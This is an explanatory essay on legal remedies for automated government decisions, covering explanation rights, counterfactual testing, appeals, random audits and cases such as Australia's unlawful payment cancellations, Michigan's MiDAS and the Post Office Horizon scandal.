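The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision is only partly automated. Under Article 86, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain clearly the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A payment program that follows rules written entirely by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so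 the café worker could not use Article 86 to question the 50-cent formula.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed provisions include the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86 itself. Article 86 will therefore probably take effect in practice on 2 December 2027, although a claimant could argue for the earlier date.

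### Visa applicants and engaged couples

Rights to an explanation usually apply only once a decision has been made, so they usually don't cover triage. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort applications for temporary visas by complexity. The model can find some applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse a visa. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's account of this system with what applicants discuss among themselves. They read the department's published impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read those in the three topics specific to these visas, about 5 percent of all the posts.

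The department rated the system's effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It kept a decision tree, a model people can read, when reviewers suggested trying more complex ones. But the assessment gives little detail about which facts make an application complex, and the department keeps many of the supporting documents private.

Applicants compare cases to work out what they have not been told. One post described a traveller who needed a visa for a four-hour layover, reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and was refused for insufficient assets without being told what would have been enough. Others tried to work out whether an American visa would speed up the process. One pregnant woman who wanted her parents' support asked whether to reapply for them at once or wait until the next year, because she feared that another refusal would hurt later applications. Das and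 colleagues conclude that applicants lack access to the decision logic, face different exposure depending on their nationality and country, and bear burdens from waiting that the impact assessment misses.

The study is better evidence of confusion than of harm from the algorithm. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and their complaints about refusals concern decisions that officers made. Officers do not see the triage rules or the model's analysis, which should protect them from automation bias, but the officer who signs a refusal therefore can't explain why the file waited for months.

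Britain's Home Office uses a tool to help decide which planned marriages to investigate as shams. According to Legal Action Group, couples may receive a letter about an investigation without learning that software played a part. From 2020 to 2022, the charity Public Law Project made freedom of information requests and learned that the tool had eight criteria, but the Home Office revealed only two of them, the couple's age difference and their shared travel. The tool was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and officials had continuing concerns about bias in its training data. In early 2023 the Home Office disclosed that there were now six criteria, without explaining when or why it had changed them, so the charity's earlier findings might have been out of date.

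### A dossier for each model

Caputo's proposed dossier would deal with that problem directly. For each AI system it relies on, an agency would record:

- its purpose and its role in decisions;
- the sources and gaps in its data;
- test results, including results for different groups and attempts to make it fail;
- how staff will monitor it, and who is responsible;
- every change, with the reason;
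- what the vendor refuses to disclose, and why.

The dossier would become part of the official record of a decision, so a claimant could challenge weak testing in court. A judge could let the claimant's experts see trade secrets under a protective order. If each notice also stated the software version, a couple under investigation could find out which criteria applied to them.

Waldman (2019) argues in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* that organisations turn procedural duties to their own ends, and that completed assessments and checklists do not prove that an algorithm respects social values. Somebody independent has to test the algorithm. A dossier is an agency's own explanation of its system, and it could be complete and carefully written even if the system treats the café worker wrongly.

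### Testing a decision by changing the inputs

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes letting the person affected run that test. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system. They could submit up to 50 variations of their details and see how the score changed, without seeing the code. The organisation would have to keep the version of the system that made the decision. If the score changed enough, the person would have grounds for appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

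The method would work well on the invented benefit's pay-date error, which payslips alone may not reveal. If a recipient whose employer pays every four weeks entered $300 in each of two fortnights instead of $600 in one, the total payment would rise from $875 to $950. To show that $950 is right, the recipient would still need to know that the statute counts money when people earn it.

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases. Among the cases that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation they had received made little difference. As Stewart accepts, these figures can't show that access wins cases, because lawyers tend to take on and pursue strong claims. The coding also makes the figures less reliable. One researcher classified every case, some totals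 differ between tables, and in borderline cases a claimant who could make specific, testable allegations counted as having partial access. Such claimants would be more likely to win anyway. A better argument for the proposal is that people should not lose because they could not check the evidence.

### Gaming and privacy

Keeping the benefit formula secret protects nothing, since a recipient who learns it has only learned the law. With the fraud model, however, a cheat could use tests to learn how to lower a score without reconstructing the whole model. Stewart argues that 50 tests are too few to reconstruct a complicated model, but if the model has ten yes-or-no inputs, ten tests would show which single change brings a score below 0.7. People can also pool their results, as the visa applicants already do with their waiting times, and 100 recipients would have 5,000 tests between them. Stewart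 would therefore have licensed representatives run the tests on fraud systems. Following Jorgensen's argument, the agency could still publish factors such as late reporting, which people can avoid only by reporting on time.

Agencies and vendors could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the live system, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test cases differently.

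Privacy limits what an agency can show. A recipient can check the payment formula using their own records, but a Houston teacher could not verify a score without the test results of other teachers' pupils. An independent expert under a duty of confidence could check those results without revealing them to the teacher or the public.

If the agency has matched the café worker to somebody else's payroll record, a detailed notice will reveal a stranger's wages and employer. The notice should include enough for the worker to recognise the mistake, such as the employer's name, the amount and the date, but leave out the tax number and date of birth. The agency should also promise not to treat a recipient's test entries as reports of income. Otherwise someone who typed in $600 to see what would happen might receive a debt notice for it.

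## Appeals, audits and the correction of mass errors

A clear notice helps only if a person who disagrees with the decision can get it changed. The recipient of the invented benefit whose employer pays every four weeks loses $75 each time because the software counts earnings by pay date. Several remedies exist, but most can fix only part of this problem.

### What each remedy can change

Internal correction is the quickest remedy. An officer who understands the mistake can pay the $75 the same day but can't rewrite the program, so the loss will recur unless somebody reports the fault. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the country's new disability insurance law lets the head of the agency backdate a corrected decision to the day of the computer's decision. The agency must also list in its annual report the kinds of automated action it found to be wrong, but it doesn't have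 to say how many there were.

In a merits review, a tribunal can make the decision afresh. It can read the statute, decide that "earned" refers to the date of the work, and order the right payment, but the order covers only one person. Tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, and the department kept using it on other people.

In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful, though few people can afford to go to court over $75. The court will usually send the case back to the agency instead of setting the amount itself, but its ruling on what "earned" means applies to everyone in the same position.

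An ombudsman investigates complaints free of charge and can examine a whole system, including why a programmer chose a particular payment date. But an ombudsman can normally only recommend changes. Australia's aged-care department, for example, merely "noted" a recommendation to restore an override.

Collective action lets people share the cost of a lawsuit, including the cost of hiring an expert to examine the code, which one person's loss would not justify. But many of these cases settle, and a settlement may compensate people for past losses without changing the software.

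A recipient whose missing payments led to bank charges or eviction needs a right to damages, because repayment returns only the missing money.

### When a reviewer can only repeat the assessment

Merits review works only if the reviewer can reach a different answer. Australia is about to restrict reviewers' ability to do so in the NDIS, its disability insurance scheme. Participants can currently ask the agency to review most decisions about their plans, normally within three months, and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. One new limit already applies. Since 1 October 2026, new and reassessed plans have included a 50 percent cut to budgets for social and community participation and a 10 percent cut to some budgets for building daily skills, according to People with Disability Australia's guide *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026). Some supports are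 exempt, but where the cuts apply, a tribunal bound by the same law would presumably have to make them too.

A bigger change begins on 1 April 2027, when the agency will start moving participants to a new kind of plan. The move is due to finish by the end of 2030. An assessor will interview each person, and a formula in the scheme's rules will turn the assessment into a budget. Guardian Australia reported that managers had told staff the tribunal would only be able to send a plan back for another assessment. According to CathNews, Matthew Swainson, a deputy chief executive of the agency, then confirmed to senators that participants would no longer be able to appeal to the tribunal against their total funding. Lyons (2025), in *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*, qualifies this with "in most cases".

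The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes the change in milder terms in *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026). It says that the route to the tribunal stays the same, and that the tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the formula correctly. It also says the tribunal can arrange a replacement assessment. The accounts differ on whether the tribunal can finish a case itself, but neither describes a power to set a budget that the formula would not produce.

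Suppose the formula gives someone A$60,000, but the person needs two carers to lift them safely, which brings the cost of their support to A$75,000. If the assessor forgot to record the second carer, a new assessment can correct this. If the assessment has no question about lifting, every new assessment will produce A$60,000 again. Repeating an assessment can correct random slips, but not errors built into the assessment or the formula. If assessors slip at random in 10 percent of cases, a second assessment will correct about nine in ten of those slips.

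The law passed in August 2026 makes such errors harder to challenge. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the formula may set an amount below the actual cost of a support, and it may cap what the scheme pays. A participant could prove that a bathroom conversion costs A$40,000 and still lose if the cap were A$30,000. The rules may also list information that assessors must ignore. Asking for a replacement assessment is risky because it can lower the budget as well as raise it.

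The government justifies the change by saying that the scheme has had no standard way to record people's needs, which has led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. The concern is fair, because if a tribunal can award any amount, people who appeal may get more than people with the same needs who don't. But the tribunal could follow the formula in ordinary cases and depart from it, with written reasons, when someone shows that the formula missed a real need.

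Some of this could still change. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, asks the public when reviewers should arrange a replacement assessment. An independent review of the new law, due to start in October 2027, must also consider how the law affects appeal rights.

### Why appeals miss most errors

Even a tribunal with full powers sees only the cases that people bring to it. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5 percent of them wrong. If 2 percent of people appeal and half of them succeed:

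errors = 100,000 × 5% = 5,000

errors corrected = 100,000 × 2% × 50% = 1,000

The other 4,000 errors, 80 percent of the total, remain uncorrected. This example is fairly generous to appeals because it assumes that people with a wrong decision are much more likely to appeal. One in five of them does, compared with about one in 95 of those whose decisions were right. If both groups appealed at the same rate, only 100 of the 2,000 appeals would concern a wrong decision.

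The success rate of appeals is also a poor measure of the error rate. Half of these appeals succeed, although only 5 percent of the decisions are wrong. A low number of appeals doesn't show that few decisions are wrong either, since people may not have understood the letter or may have decided that $75 was not worth the trouble.

### What a random audit adds

An agency can estimate its error rate by picking decisions at random and having experienced staff decide them again from the original evidence. If they find 20 errors in 400 cases, the best estimate is 5 percent. The usual approximation for the margin of error is:

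margin = 2 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = about 2.2 percentage points

A more exact method gives a range of roughly 3 to 8 percent, so the 100,000 decisions probably include between 3,000 and 8,000 errors. To halve the margin, the agency would have to check four times as many cases.

The audit corrects only 20 cases directly, but those cases can reveal why the errors happened. If 12 of the 20 involve employers who pay every four weeks, the agency can search its records for everyone else with that pay pattern. Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects 100 people in 100,000, a random sample of 400 has about a 67 percent chance of missing all of them. Agencies also need to follow up unusual complaints and test the software on difficult invented cases.

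Auditors should sample people the system did not flag as well as people it did. If they check only flagged cases, they can find false accusations but not fraud the model missed or recipients the agency is underpaying. The pay-date fault raises no flag because the payslips match the agency's records.

Suppose the system flags 6,500 of 100,000 recipients, and the agency audits 200 people from each group:

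| | Recipients | Errors in 200 audited cases | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,500 | 150 | 4,875 |
| Not flagged | 93,500 | 4 | 1,870 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 6,745 |

The overall error rate is about 6.7 percent. Combining the two samples without adjusting for group size would give 154 errors in 400 cases, or 38.5 percent, which is far too high. An audit of flagged cases alone would miss more than a quarter of the errors. The second estimate is rough because it depends on only four errors, so the agency should check more unflagged cases before relying on it.

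### Australia's unlawful payment cancellations

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework made unlawful decisions for two years while working exactly as its designers intended. Job seekers on income support must meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. At the third, the government cancels their payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

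Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response, for instance when somebody missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody had changed the software. When an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment at once, before the official could consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

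This happened to 964 people before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. The department told the Ombudsman that it meant the amendment to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, and its lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. Quality checks missed the problem, and the department took too long to act after somebody noticed it.

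The pause also did not cover automatic cancellations under a different section of the law. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled this way, and the department did not pause these cancellations until 24 September. The department's head wrote to the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations in December, five months after the first pause.

Appeals were unlikely to expose this fault. Someone who had missed an appointment because of a late bus would argue about the bus. Perhaps neither they nor the official realised that the official could reject the excuse and still leave the payment alone. The decisions against the 964 people were unlawful, but some of these people might have lost their payments even if officials had considered leaving them alone, so the figure does not show how many penalties were undeserved.

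The Ombudsman's first report, in August 2025, found that both DEWR and Services Australia, which makes the payments, had acted contrary to law. DEWR's head had also failed to issue protections that Parliament had required in 2022 for people using the department's digital services. The department had drafted them but was waiting for the government's general policy on automated decisions. Meanwhile, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system and found that it had become increasingly unstable. Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

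The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the department could ensure they were lawful. He also asked both agencies to plan how to find and correct errors, including ways to compensate large groups without assessing each case individually. The department accepted all the recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reported that the department was reviewing each affected case and paying compensation.

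A second report followed on 9 December 2025. It was to cover the fairness of the decisions, the role of the private firms that supervise job seekers, and the plan to repair the harm. *Vague and incoherent*, by the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group that wants all such penalties to stop, takes its title from the Ombudsman's description of that plan. DEWR again accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

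Paying four weeks' support to all 964 people would have been a simpler and affordable remedy. The Ombudsman gives the usual range of the payment as A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight, so the total would have cost between A$1.4 million and A$1.6 million. Some people would have received money they might lawfully have lost, but officials can't easily reconstruct, years later, how they would have used a discretion they didn't know they had. The department could then have individually assessed larger losses, such as those of people who took months to get back on the payment.

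### Damages for false fraud findings

Michigan refunded money it had taken through MiDAS, the unemployment system that turned missing information into fraud findings. The refunds did not compensate people for the consequences of losing the money. Grant Bauserman, whom the state had wrongly accused of fraud, was among those who sued for damages. The agency had demanded nearly $20,000 from him and taken his tax refunds before it withdrew the accusation.

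The state first argued that the claimants had sued too late. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from when the state took their property, not from when it issued the fraud notices. This matters in automated cases because some people learn about a decision only when the state takes their money.

The court returned to the case in 2022 and ruled by four votes to three that people could claim damages for a breach of their right to due process under the state constitution. A court should not award damages if the constitution leaves the remedy to another branch of government, or if the legislature has provided an adequate remedy. The majority found that neither exception applied, because an appeal within the benefits system could correct a fraud finding but not compensate for the harm the finding had caused. The dissenters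 thought creating such a remedy was a job for the legislature.

The state settled later that year for $20 million. That would be about $455 for each of the roughly 44,000 fraud findings the agency had reversed, although the lawsuit did not cover everyone. The ruling may have a larger effect on future systems, because an agency that could owe damages as well as refunds has a financial reason to check its findings before taking money. The ruling applies only in Michigan, and other American states differ on whether people can sue for damages under their state constitutions.

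### The presumption that computers work

Appeals and lawsuits also depend on who has to prove that the software was wrong. In England, criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

The rule used to favour defendants, because a 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical as computers became more common and complex, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then fell back on an older presumption that mechanical devices were working properly. That presumption is sensible for a traffic light, which usually fails visibly, but accounting software can run normally for months and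 still produce a false balance in a few branches.

The Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon kept the accounts of post office branches, most of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay the money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon.

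Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after Horizon had shown a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records that might reveal faults in the system. They needed them to challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled them. The café worker would be in a similar position if a tribunal presumed that a payroll match was right while the agency controlled the list of known matching errors.

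The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, it blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew. Many defendants had also pleaded guilty under pressure. A different rule of evidence would have made it harder to prosecute without an honest search for faults, though it would not have forced the Post Office to carry one out.

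Reforming the law on computer evidence has taken longer than overturning the convictions. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence. It suggested exempting routine items, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from any new rule so that prosecutors would not need an expert in every case. The presumption that computers work correctly was still in force when the call closed in April 2025. A workable replacement would require whoever relies on the software to disclose its known faults, error logs and recent changes before asking anyone to disprove its result.

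### Should courts defer to audited systems?

Caputo proposes a standard of review he calls "deference to audit". American judges would check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. Technical auditors would check how the system behaved, and one audit could support many decisions. Caputo also argues that monitoring a system is cheaper and less harmful than waiting for lawsuits, which reveal a fault only after it has hurt somebody.

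The proposal would give agencies a reason to measure their errors, and judges are better at checking whether a test took place than at checking a model. But an audit shows only how accurate a system is on average. If the software gets 99 percent of 100,000 decisions right, 1,000 people still have a wrong one. A court that upheld a decision because the system had passed its audit would be treating each of those people as probably one of the other 99,000. Raising a debt because of a fraud score relies on the same kind of inference.

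Courts could avoid this by deferring only on general questions. A good audit is relevant evidence that payroll matching is a reasonable method, if a recipient argues that the agency should never have used it. But the audit is irrelevant when a recipient argues that the record belongs to somebody else, and the tribunal should then look at the record. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Heckler v. Campbell*, where a rule could settle what jobs existed but not what Carmen Campbell was able to do.

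Auditors also have to check that the procedures the software follows comply with the statute. The Australian cancellation system followed the department's procedures, so auditors who compared its results only with those procedures could have passed all 964 unlawful decisions. Judges should therefore decide for themselves what the law requires, and defer to an audit only on whether the software does it.

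### Pausing a system and repairing the harm

An agency should decide before launch what would make it pause an automated system. For the invented benefit, it could promise to stop raising automated debts if the low end of an audit's estimated error rate exceeds 2 percent. Finding 20 errors in 400 cases would trigger a pause, since the low end is about 3 percent. Credible legal advice that the decisions may be unlawful should also trigger one, even if nobody has counted the errors.

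A pause should stop the harmful action and leave payments running. If the agency switched off the whole system, 100,000 people might be unable to pay their rent because the software had wrongly flagged a few thousand. The official responsible for the system needs authority to order a pause without waiting for a minister, and should check the next day that the debts or cancellations have stopped. The 45 later cancellations in Australia are a good reason to check every legal power under which the software can take the same action.

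The agency then has to find everyone affected, starting by preserving the old software, its settings and the original data. For the pay-date fault, it can run a corrected program on every past payment and compare the results. The search should include people who have left the benefit, people who paid without complaining, and people who have died, whose families may be owed the money. If the records can't show who lost money, the agency should write to everyone who might have, and ask a specific question they can answer without old payslips.

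People should not have to apply for money that the agency can calculate. If 10,000 recipients each lost $975 and only 30 percent of them applied, the agency would keep $6.8 million that it owed to the other 7,000. It can instead pay $975 into each recipient's account and send a letter explaining the calculation and how to claim for further losses. If the corrected program shows that some people received too much, the agency should normally waive the debt, because the agency made the mistake.

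Britain eventually took this approach to the Horizon convictions. An Act of Parliament in May 2024 quashed the convictions that met its conditions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, without requiring anyone to appeal. Parliament accepted the risk of clearing some guilty people because hearing hundreds of appeals would have taken years and many victims no longer trusted the courts. People still had to apply for compensation and declare that they had not committed the offence. They could choose a fixed £600,000 or an individual assessment.

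Automatic repair can also fail, because the program that searches for victims may contain a mistake. Before closing the case, the agency should have an independent auditor examine a random sample of the people the search left out. If 3 of 300 lost money, about 900 of the 90,000 recipients the search left out may be owed a payment, and the agency has to search again.
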